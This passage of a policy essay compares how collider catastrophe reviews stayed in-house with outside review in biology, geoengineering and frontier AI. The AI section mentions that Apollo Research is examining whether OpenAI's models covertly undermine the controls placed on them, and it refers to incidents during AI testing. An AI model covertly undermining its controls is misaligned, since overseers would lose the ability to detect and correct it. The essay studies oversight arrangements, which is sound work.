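Physicists expected more alarms. Tom Ludlam, RHIC's associate project director, told MSNBC that speculation about disaster came with every big new machine. In an essay for other physicists, *Disaster caused by Heavy Ion Collisions at RHIC?*, Brindejonc and van Hees (2000) complained of "crackpots" who saw danger each time accelerators reached a higher energy range. According to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *SBU Professor, Historian, Puts “Doomsday” Scenarios in Perspective*, the historian Robert Crease says the fear had surfaced at places including RHIC, the Bevalac and a cyclotron laboratory at Michigan State University. A director in 1999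 could reasonably assume that a review body created for RHIC would soon have more work.

A laboratory that feared losing control of later projects would have understood the proposals correctly, because the reformers wanted independent review to extend beyond particle physics. Posner's board would have covered nanotechnology as well as high-energy physics. Cartlidge reports that Johnson believes his method for judging the LHC would also suit cases about genetic engineering and artificial intelligence.

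It is harder to show that this fear influenced anyone's decision. The closest evidence is Roy's warning to CERN against national licensing, but that warning was about radiation. Apparently no director of either laboratory has publicly said he kept a catastrophe review in-house to protect later projects, so commentators have had to infer the motive from what the laboratories did. Kapusta, who was about to work on an LHC experiment, discussed Posner's board without mentioning a fear of precedent. He called Posner's perspective legitimate and could see why a lawyer would want opposing teams, though he thought Marburger had done the right thing. He proposed that physicists communicate better with the public.

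### The Super Collider

Commentators who make the inference often mention the Superconducting Super Collider, which was to collide protons in a 52-mile tunnel near Waxahachie, Texas, at nearly three times the LHC's design energy. Congress cancelled it in October 1993, after spending $2 billion of a projected $10 billion. Many of its physicists lost their jobs just as universities were cutting hiring in the field. Ten years later, one particle physicist said graduate students were still "staying away in droves".

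Johnson writes that cancellation is essentially the only catastrophe all particle physicists take seriously. The Super Collider's backers partly blamed its cancellation on divisions among physicists, some of whom had opposed the collider in the hope of getting its money. In Johnson's view, the lesson was that physicists had to unite and anticipate political threats. There is some direct evidence that physicists felt threatened. In 2008 Michelangelo Mangano, who worked on the LHC safety case, told an Oxford audience that most of CERN's member governments were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity to shut down the place". Marburger also knew the Super Collider's story at first hand, having chaired the board of the university consortium in charge of building it.

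None of this shows that he was thinking of the Super Collider when he appointed his panel. Congress canceled the collider over money and politics, and safety reviewers played no part. But the cancellation does explain why physicists might see any new body with the power to delay a project as another threat to the project's survival, even if they thought the physical danger was low.

### Courts and endless claims

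Physicists and judges have both openly expressed concern about involving courts. Don Lincoln, a Fermilab physicist who also worked on an LHC experiment, told Cartlidge that the American adversarial system can give too much weight to arguments unsupported by the science. He would hate to see a project's fate "rest on a silver tongue instead of a scientific fact". The German constitutional judges who rejected the LHC complaint in 2010 feared a flood of invented warnings. The US Supreme Court expressed a broader version of this concern in a 1984 case that Johnson quotes, explaining that Congress had wanted to prevent "judicial 'second-guessing'" of policy decisions through lawsuits for damages.

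The worry has some basis. Opponents who sued to stop the LHC cited, among other scenarios, a "bosenova", in which the liquid helium that cools the magnets would explode like a small supernova and destroy part of Switzerland and France. Johnson traces the idea almost entirely to one science blogger. Physicists had observed the effect only in rubidium, which behaves very differently from helium, and two CERN theorists wrote a paper pointing this out. Inventing such a scenario takes much less work than refuting it. If an experiment had to stop until every such claim was refuted, a few persistent people could keep a collider switched off for years. Johnson himself concedes that "frivolous objectors" could manipulate courts that simply chose to be safe rather than sorry.

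### Narrow triggers

Johnson answers this concern by opening the courts only to a small class of dangers, which he calls catastrophic and irreversible ultrahazards. He defines an ultrahazard as an activity in which a small trigger can release much larger forces that threaten other people, the classic example being a broken reservoir. An ultrahazard is catastrophic and irreversible if it could kill millions of people or permanently transform the planet, so that paying damages afterward would be useless. A single collision of nuclei qualifies, as does a single software error that sends a plutonium-powered spacecraft into the atmosphere. Climate change does not qualify, because its trigger is the activity of whole societies over decades.

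Johnson argues that such a narrow category would not expose every government decision to litigation. He is probably right about most government decisions, but the category is less narrow than it sounds. He says the colliders and the plutonium probes are not isolated cases, gives the mishandling of influenza and smallpox samples as another example, and expects such risks to multiply. His proposal would also let courts review any agency project that "allegedly" poses such a danger, so the inventor of the bosenova could allege one as easily as a physicist could.

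Requiring that qualified people have described a specific mechanism for the disaster would address the fear of endless claims more directly than setting a minimum size, because a person who invents a disaster can make it as large as the law requires. This rule would probably have allowed a review of strangelets but not of the bosenova.

A standing body's authority can also shrink. The US government relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA as evidence of safety accumulated, and a law creating a reviewer for colliders could make the reviewer's powers expire unless Congress renewed them.

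### Routine review

Kent told Cartlidge that he would rather have independent experts assess an experiment before anyone builds it than have a laboratory set up a panel in response to media interest. This would save money and might also alarm people less.

Appointing a special panel signals that a laboratory may be worried about its machine. Suppose a citizen thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a laboratory is privately worried, and that a worried laboratory would appoint a panel nine times in ten, but an unworried one only one time in ten. When he hears about a panel, he should raise his estimate to about 8 percent. If the law requires a review of every large machine, worried and unworried laboratories both hold reviews, so news of one should leave his estimate at 1 percent. Kennedy's 1963 memorandum had a similar advantage, because its clause about allegations covered even experiments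 that the agency was sure were harmless.

RHIC offers a small test of this. Before commissioning of its two rings began in June 1999, the collider had to pass an Accelerator Readiness Review, which covered environment, safety and health. Brookhaven National Laboratory mentioned the review briefly in its bulletin, and nobody seems to have taken it as an admission that the machine was dangerous. But when Marburger had four physicists examine a danger they thought absurd, it made news around the world. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the readiness review did not consider whether the collider could destroy the world. A routine review that did might still frighten people if it published a numerical estimate. NASA's environmental review of Cassini was compulsory, and protesters still seized on its estimate of 5,000 deaths.

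## Testing the explanations against fields that did get outside review

All five explanations fit the colliders reasonably well, so it is hard to tell which of them matter. Other fields provide a test. If a field got outside review despite one of these obstacles, that obstacle cannot be enough by itself to prevent review. It might still have been decisive in another field where it coincided with other obstacles.

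Few of the reviewers in these fields were fully independent, so it matters who appointed them and what they could stop.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biochemists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. They feared that a common gut bacterium might pick up a toxin gene or DNA from a cancer-causing virus, then escape and infect people. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* points out that most of these researchers were biochemists, who had less experience managing biological risks than microbiologists did.

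The first demand for caution came from the leaders of the field. In April 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg gathered seven scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and in July he and ten others, including Baltimore, published a letter in *Science* in which they asked colleagues to stop two types of experiment. *Trust in Science* describes these as putting genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into DNA that copies itself, and putting DNA from animal viruses into such DNA. The signatories also included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent recombinant DNA technology, and most of the work cited in the letter was the signatories' own. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

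The signatories also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers, physicians and journalists. They agreed that researchers should design containment into each experiment and match it to the estimated risk. Scheffler (2025) explains in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that the meeting was about the conditions for doing the research, not whether to do it. NIH issued its guidelines on June 23, 1976, which set four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and called for using strains of bacteria unlikely to spread to humans.

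Most members of the committee that drafted the guidelines were professional biomedical researchers, so insiders largely kept control at the national level. But NIH could make its grants conditional on following the guidelines, so the guidelines had force at every university it funded.

The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, brought in reviewers from outside science. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory there, and had advertised a public meeting about it in the classified section of a local newspaper without mentioning recombinant DNA. Several of Harvard's own biologists objected, including Ruth Hubbard, who asked whether visitors to the building might become infected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting Harvard, learned of the dispute from a newspaper story in June 1976.

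The city council held its first hearing on the day NIH released its guidelines. Berg and the Nobel laureate James Watson wrote to Vellucci because they feared he would ban the research altogether, but *A Controversy On Tape* suggests that their letters had little effect. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the council voted 5-4 on July 7 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments and for a board to examine the question. Science for the People was a left-wing group of scientists whose local members had helped start the controversy.

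James Sullivan, the city manager, had to choose the board. In his letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) explained that some people wanted a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens. He rejected this because he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. Others wanted knowledgeable biologists because the subject was so complex. He rejected this too, because the question had reached the city through a dispute among scientists, and it would be "extremely difficult to find knowledgeable scientists who did not have preconceived views". He also worried about letting scientists control experiments in which they had an interest.

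Sullivan appointed nine residents instead. They included the health commissioner, a physician trained in infectious diseases, a nurse, a nun who helped run a hospital, a structural engineer, and a businessman and former mayor. They could hire scientific consultants with his approval. They could also ask Harvard and MIT for laboratory designs and for reports from the universities' safety committees.

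After several months of questioning experts, the board recommended allowing P3 research with precautions beyond NIH's, such as monitoring the health of laboratory workers. It reported that, because of its broad membership, sympathy for institutions that might lose money "was never an issue in the deliberations". The Harvard Crimson found that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, were both impressed. The Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported that the resulting ordinance passed unanimously, with even Vellucci voting for it. The text adopted by the Cambridge City Council banned P4 research, created a permanent Cambridge Biohazards Committee, and required laboratories to write a manual of procedures for the committee to review.

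The scientists did not see this as a victory. David Baltimore, an MIT virologist who had signed the 1974 letter, wrote to his university that "we need to be cloning now" and complained that the city forbade work NIH would allow.

By 1979, Cambridge's permanent committee had lost so many members that it could not enforce anything, and a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the rules. The rules came back because Biogen, a new biotechnology firm, wanted settled requirements before it spent millions of dollars on a planned Cambridge laboratory. Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but objected to renewing its permit every year. Its finance chief in Geneva preferred Cambridge to neighboring cities partly because there "the battle […] has been fought". Another firm, the Genetics Institute, had tried neighboring Somerville, which had no rules, and gave up after 200 worried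 residents came to a meeting.

By 2024 about ninety communities around Boston had their own rules, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology research in the world. Scheffler argues that local regulation helped the industry by making the public's reaction more predictable. Biogen also wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT, and some Californian companies chose towns with looser rules, so the regulations probably explain little of the industry's growth there. But they did not drive the industry away, though a laboratory director who feared a precedent might have expected them to.

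The 1976 guidelines have survived, with revisions, for half a century. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy covering all biohazards. The additions would include natural, unmodified agents that cause human disease, and compliance would still be a condition of receiving a grant.

### Enhanced pathogens

In 2011 scientists announced they had made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between mammals. Critics feared that an accident with such a virus could start a pandemic. The researchers voluntarily stopped work until January 2013, and Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, reports that the US government issued new policies the next month. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, has pressed for tighter rules ever since the experiments, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2022) in the *New York Times*.

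The Obama administration went further in October 2014 and paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS, meaning experiments that could make those viruses more dangerous. The pause followed a summer of accidents at federal laboratories, including one that might have exposed government staff to live anthrax. In 2017 the first Trump administration replaced the pause with a framework under which the health department reviewed each proposal before funding it. The reviewers did not work in the laboratories, but they belonged to the department that wanted to fund the research.

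A federal advisory board began discussing broader rules in January 2020, then paused so its members could deal with Covid. It eventually produced a set of proposals (Zimmer and Mueller 2023). By the time the Biden administration adopted a new policy in May 2024, some researchers wanted an independent agency to decide on risky experiments, while others feared that strict rules would stifle useful work without making anyone safer (Zimmer and Mueller 2024). The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summarized an assessment that welcomed the policy's strong oversight but noted that it covered only government-funded research.

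That policy barely took effect. In May 2025, President Trump's executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025) suspended funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function work and called for a stricter policy. The White House missed its own deadline, Reason (2025) reported that September.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026), prohibits federal funding for research likely to have any of seven results, such as making an agent spread more easily or reviving an extinct one, if serious harm to society could follow. Agencies may fund work that could lead to one of these results, but only after review by a single Independent Third-Party Review Body. Its members must have no conflicts of interest. They are to make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable, and publish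 an annual report. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose current funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

On paper, this is closer to Posner's permanent board than anything in particle physics, but it would have fewer powers. The agencies that fund the research set up the board, and it advises them instead of issuing orders. The process also starts with the researcher, who must declare whether a proposal might be dangerous. Kennedy's 1963 procedure had the same weakness, but this board may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that an experiment raises no concern.

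Under the policy, an experiment has the potential for a dangerous result only if experts generally expect that result with a "non-trivial likelihood". Results they consider "technically possible, but highly unlikely" do not count. Under an equivalent rule for physics, RHIC would have needed no review, because experts described a strangelet disaster in roughly those terms. The government has created an outside reviewer for pathogens without deciding what to do about very improbable catastrophes.

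Agencies had 90 days to establish the board and 120 to publish guidance, according to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026). Those deadlines fell in October and November 2026. It is unclear whether the board has started work. Projects that NIH had already flagged were to stay paused until NIH had its own rules, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that there were forty of these projects and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

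Even Lipsitch is uneasy about the policy, which he thinks could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an officer of the American Society for Microbiology said the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research. A physicist who feared that oversight would spread beyond the original danger could cite the tuberculosis projects. The fear of precedent was reasonable in this field, but it did not prevent regulation.

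### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by spraying particles into the stratosphere. Harvard's SCoPEx experiment would have used a balloon to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust at a height of 20 kilometres and measure the effects. Although nobody seriously thought that so little dust would harm the climate, opponents worried that a small experiment would make a large one more acceptable and weaken the effort to cut emissions.

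Harvard appointed an advisory committee of outsiders in 2019. Two years later the researchers planned to test the balloon's equipment over northern Sweden without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous people of the region, objected along with Swedish environmental groups. The committee recommended postponing the flight until the project had consulted people in Sweden, and the researchers complied. In March 2024 Harvard announced the end of the project, which had never flown the balloon.

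The committee was only partly independent, because the university chose to create it and it could only advise. But unlike the collider panels, it considered whether the public should have a say as well as whether the experiment was physically safe. It also treated the lack of public consultation as reason enough to wait.

Britain had abandoned an earlier outdoor experiment, SPICE, in 2012. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want to Talk About Solar Geoengineering and You Should Too!* attributes both failures to a lack of public support from the start. In its contrasting example, Australian researchers trying to protect the Great Barrier Reef by brightening clouds consulted the public and met little opposition. Its account draws on a panel that wanted more research, and the reef's popularity probably helped as much as the consultation did.

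Local government stepped in soon after SCoPEx ended. In spring 2024, University of Washington researchers began spraying sea-salt particles from an old aircraft carrier in Alameda, California. The city stopped them, and in June its council refused to let them continue, although the city's consultants had found no measurable health risk. Tennessee and Florida have since banned geoengineering.

Elsewhere, oversight of geoengineering experiments depends on who funds them. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which has a program of about $76 million, has appointed an outside committee to oversee its outdoor experiments. Stardust, an American-Israeli company developing its own particles, has raised about $60 million from investors and has no comparable committee. The Federation of American Scientists found no multilateral framework for this research and no suitable forum for negotiating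 one.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism might evade immune systems and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check, so it could spread through people, animals and plants. Some of the 38 had been working toward mirror cells. The group thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try to create one unless strong evidence showed it to be safe.

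Mirror organisms are the most like strangelets of the four hazards. There has never been an accident, the argument rests on theory, and in the worst case the harm would spread without limit. The warning still led to action quickly. In 2025 scientists met to discuss limits on the research, and the US National Academies began a review. In July 2026, nineteen months after the warning, the US government added mirror organisms to its prohibited research in a one-line footnote.

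This is a ban on federal funding, so it leaves outsiders no experiment to review, though work that might lead toward a mirror organism would presumably go to the new board. 虎嗅网 notes that no government has yet passed a law against creating mirror life, and that scientists disagree about a ban. A laboratory that takes no federal money can still try to create it.

The ban was easy to adopt partly because it came early. Some researchers gave up a line of work they had hoped to pursue, but no one had to shut down a finished machine. Calogero and Kent had wanted physicists to assess collider risks at a similarly early stage.

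### The cases against the five obstacles

In the table, "yes" means the obstacle was present when people began asking for review. The entries for nuclear launches refer to the White House approval procedure, and those for the LHC cover both of CERN's panels.

| Case | Only insiders thought competent | No regulator with authority | Danger thought negligible | No organized constituency | Fear of precedent | Result |
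|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RHIC | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Probably | In-house panel |
| LHC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Probably | In-house panels |
| Nuclear launches | Yes | No | Yes | At first | Partly | White House approval |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | NIH guidelines, then a citizens' board and a city ordinance |
| Enhanced pathogens | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Federal review, then a planned independent board |
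| SCoPEx | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Outside advisory committee |
| Mirror bacteria | Partly | Yes | No | Mostly | Partly | Federal funding ban |

None of the obstacles fully explains the absence of independent review. Sullivan appointed a nun and a structural engineer despite the claim that only insiders are competent. SCoPEx got a committee and mirror bacteria research got a funding ban, although no regulator had clear authority over either. NASA's launches needed White House approval even when the estimated risk was tiny. Scientists won the restriction on mirror bacteria with hardly any public campaign. Biologists lost some control of their work even though they feared this at least as much as physicists did.

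The claim about competence explains the least, because specialists made it in nearly every field, whether or not the field got outside review. A lack of jurisdiction also explains little where a funder can attach conditions to its money.

Low perceived probability and the lack of a constituency seem to matter more in combination. SCoPEx posed a negligible physical danger, but it had organized opponents. Mirror bacteria had little organized opposition, but leading scientists considered the danger serious. With the colliders, no one in the field raised a credible alarm, and no organized group outside it opposed them. Nuclear launches are the exception. Their review began before there was much protest, but several agencies already had to cooperate on each launch.

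Fear of precedent had the opposite effect with SCoPEx. The experiment's *opponents* demanded oversight mainly because they feared that one harmless flight would lead to larger ones.

### What the colliders lacked

In biology, dissent among respected insiders made the biggest difference. When Cohen and Boyer joined a call to stop experiments like their own, nobody could dismiss the worry as a layman's mistake. The dissent also weakened the argument for leaving the decision to specialists, because a city had to choose which specialists to defer to. The collider critics included excellent physicists, but no comparable group working on RHIC or the LHC asked their colleagues to pause.

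The Energy Department and CERN's member states could have attached conditions to their funding, just as NIH could in biology. But NIH supports thousands of projects in many laboratories, so it can turn down any one of them with little harm to itself. RHIC was a single machine, and a condition that delayed it would have delayed the Energy Department's own project.

A field with many laboratories also gives a reviewer steady work. The Cambridge committee became less active when it had only two universities to oversee, both already bound by NIH's rules, and became active again when companies began to arrive. A standing body that reviewed colliders might have waited a decade between cases. Posner's proposal avoided this problem by covering several fields.

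The clearest evidence about funding comes from comparisons within a field, where the science and the hazard are the same. In three fields, oversight is weaker or absent for organizations without public money. NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines bound universities that took its money but not private companies, and Congress never extended the rules to companies, though local ordinances filled that gap in many towns around Boston. In pathogen research, the 2026 policy requires institutions with federal funding to report their privately funded work of this kind, but can only encourage other institutions to adopt similar procedures. In geoengineering, the publicly funded British program has more oversight than Stardust, which is privately funded.

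People also found it easier to act on hazards that resembled accidents they knew. Vellucci, questioning a Harvard biochemist about waste, recalled waking up as a boy to find millions of dead fish in the Charles River. In 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of genetically engineered bacteria down a sink, and the company's president sampled water from the sewers. The spill apparently harmed nobody, but it showed city officials how the bacteria could get out. Strangelets resembled no accident that people knew. Mirror bacteria have no accident record either, though most people can imagine an infection that the body cannot fight.

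Local government gave residents a way to act on such fears. The chair of Harvard's biohazards committee had tried to deflect worry about Cambridge by saying that if an organism escaped, "we might as well be talking about the world". No official is clearly in charge of a risk to the whole world. Vellucci talked instead about sewers and crowded neighborhoods, which were the city's responsibility, and Massachusetts law gave cities broad powers over threats to public health. The state's highest court later upheld those powers in a case about toxic chemicals and ruled that health authorities did not have to explain their reasons.

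A town near Brookhaven could not have copied Cambridge, because local governments generally cannot regulate a federal laboratory without permission from Congress. Residents also had no local complaint about strangelets like the one they had about the reactor's tritium.

### How much seven cases can support

Five obstacles, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and seven cases cover at most seven of those. Adding the five differences, from dissent to local government, raises the number of combinations to 1,024. The cases also influenced one another, since CERN followed Brookhaven's example and biologists have invoked Asilomar in nearly every later debate about dangerous research. This comparison includes the four new fields because someone restricted or reviewed them, which makes review look easier to obtain than it is.

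The negative findings are safer, because one clear counterexample is enough to show that an obstacle does not always prevent review. But even these findings depend on what counts as review. Under the strict definition of independent review, the Cambridge citizens' board is the only clear example among the four new fields. It counts against the explanations based on competence and fear of losing control, but it provides little evidence about the one based on low probability, because many people in 1976 thought the danger was real.

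SCoPEx is a poor comparison because the flight could not have caused a catastrophe and Harvard appointed the review committee itself. Mirror bacteria are a poor comparison because the government banned the work before there was anything to review. Nuclear launches could have killed thousands but not ended human life. Federal oversight of recombinant DNA research looks much like the oversight of colliders, because researchers wrote most of their own rules.

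A physicist could also object that the biologists got outside review because their experiments were more dangerous. On this view, a more plausible hazard causes both the dissent and the review, and dissent has no separate effect. Seven cases are too few to rule this out. Recombinant DNA is some evidence against it, because the danger turned out to be far smaller than many people had feared, and scientists were already moving toward agreement by the time Cambridge acted. Sullivan appointed his board because biologists still disagreed in public, without trying to work out which of them were right.

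## The same obstacles in the oversight of AI

Biology got outside review after respected insiders asked for caution, and AI has had such insiders for years. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies are frontier AI developers, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose models. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, also signed. No director of Brookhaven or CERN ever signed a similar statement about a collider.

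Even so, these companies themselves invited the outsiders who see the most of what happens inside them. All five obstacles that kept collider reviews in-house also exist in AI, but some are much weaker and one or two are stronger.

### Who holds the evidence

A physicist who doubted the RHIC report could check it in a library, because the composition of the Moon and the frequency of supernovae were public knowledge. But most of the evidence about an unreleased AI model is on the developer's computers. This evidence includes the model itself, its training records and the logs of what it did when employees used it.

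OpenAI made a version of the competence argument in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Before releasing gpt-oss, a model anyone can download and modify, the company retrained a copy to be as dangerous as possible to see what a malicious user could achieve. It asked outsiders to review the experiments rather than repeat them, because the work required equipment and skills "not commonly available outside of major AI labs". OpenAI changed the experiments in response to the reviewers' comments and published its reasons for rejecting the suggestions it did not adopt.

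At that time OpenAI approved everything its outside assessors published, checking it for accuracy as well as confidentiality. It offered to pay all of them, though some declined, and payment never depended on the results.

Lack of skill is a smaller obstacle in AI than in particle physics, because several organizations now specialize in testing other people's models. In May, one of them, the nonprofit METR (2026), published a review of Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that the evidence did not support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too crudely worded to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. METR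 still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

Kent had done much the same with the RHIC report, accepting its conclusion but showing that the backup argument was weaker than the report claimed. In both cases outsiders found mistakes that the insiders had missed, including a simple counting error. But Kent worked from published papers, while METR used material that Anthropic had agreed to share.

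### The terms of access

Incidents during the testing of AI systems alarmed the field in the summer of 2026. That September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier AI developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks and committed Anthropic to giving this access whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon made a similar pledge.

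On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants evaluators who know how tests of AI models can go wrong, own no equity in the company and do not depend on it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, with about the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk-assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove sensitive information in categories fixed in advance, but it decides what falls into them.

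On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ for each organization. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, can study a handful of models and read their unedited written reasoning. OpenAI decides whether they get anything more. Transluce takes no payment and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

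Apollo has the longer assignment, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes. Six people will spend four months inside OpenAI examining whether models covertly undermine the controls on them and whether anyone would be able to tell. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's conditions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

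| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Agreed separately with each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but Transluce may not report results on unreleased models |
| Redaction | Within preset categories, which Anthropic applies | Confidential information, at OpenAI's request |
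| Who chose the reviewers | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Reviewers' stake | Should own no equity, though some have social ties to AI company staff | Varies: Transluce is unpaid, while Goodfire mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |
| Permanent | Open-ended, as long as Anthropic agrees | No |
| Power to stop a model | None | None |

Independent review requires reviewers whom the experimenters did not choose, and neither arrangement meets this requirement. But the reviewers in both have less of a stake in the outcome than the collider panels did. Four of the five members of CERN's 2008 panel worked for CERN, while METR and Transluce are separate nonprofits that would survive the cancellation of any particular model.

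Outsiders can also have less direct conflicts of interest. Gyges argues that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants, and quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. The position of Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is more awkward because, according to a report cited by Mowshowitz, OpenAI had considered buying it for over $5 billion and Goodfire turned the idea down. Unlike the RHIC panel, an evaluator that needs access to do its work also has a reason to stay on good terms with whoever grants it.

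Critics of OpenAI's program objected mainly to its limits. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An OpenAI employee with doubts therefore has an outside examiner on site, which a Brookhaven physicist in 1999 did not, but cannot always consult it privately. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

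The companies agreed to all of this voluntarily. Brookhaven and CERN never let an outside reviewer work inside the laboratory. Transluce's unedited findings will go to a safety committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to the company. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that such programs "may not amount to much" if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

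### What the public gets to read

METR's first report under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on November 5. It assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which matters because AI that builds better AI could advance too quickly for people to control. According to the report, Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

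*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one finding the reviewers did manage to make public. Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". An unpublished version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was true, but like the RHIC panel's "comfortable margin of error", it left readers with the more reassuring impression. Only an outsider who had seen both versions could have pointed this out.

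A statistician who reads METR's report cannot repeat what Kent did, however, because most of the numbers are missing. The public has to trust METR, much as it once had to trust Jaffe's panel. METR is more trustworthy, since it did not build the model and could disclose that the redactions were extensive. In the earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, by contrast, METR assessed the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Deeper access may turn up more information that a company wants to hide from its rivals.

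### Governments with more authority than CERN's hosts

AI developers are ordinary companies, without the legal immunity that kept national agencies from ordering CERN to submit to a review. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and restrict the model's sale in Europe or have it withdrawn. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A scientific panel, whose members must be independent of the AI companies, can alert the Commission to a dangerous model.

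This arrangement does better on the four questions about a reviewer than any review of the colliders did. The Commission chooses the experts, who gain nothing from the model's release. Its powers are permanent, and it can keep a product off the market.

The Act's weak point is that it does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think this exemption puts companies' internal testing beyond the Commission's reach. The text also supports the opposite view, because another article requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks from their *development*, as well as from their sale and use. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which arguably includes a test that affects other people's computers.

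The dispute may soon matter. Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed incidents that occurred during testing. If the exemption protects all testing before release, the Commission will be able to step in only after a model is released, like an inspector allowed into a collider only after the first collisions. A company could also keep its most capable model for its own use and never sell it in Europe.

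American law requires less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one incident. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and cannot punish employees who warn of dangers. The plan must cover models that a company uses internally, so in that respect the California law is broader than the European one.

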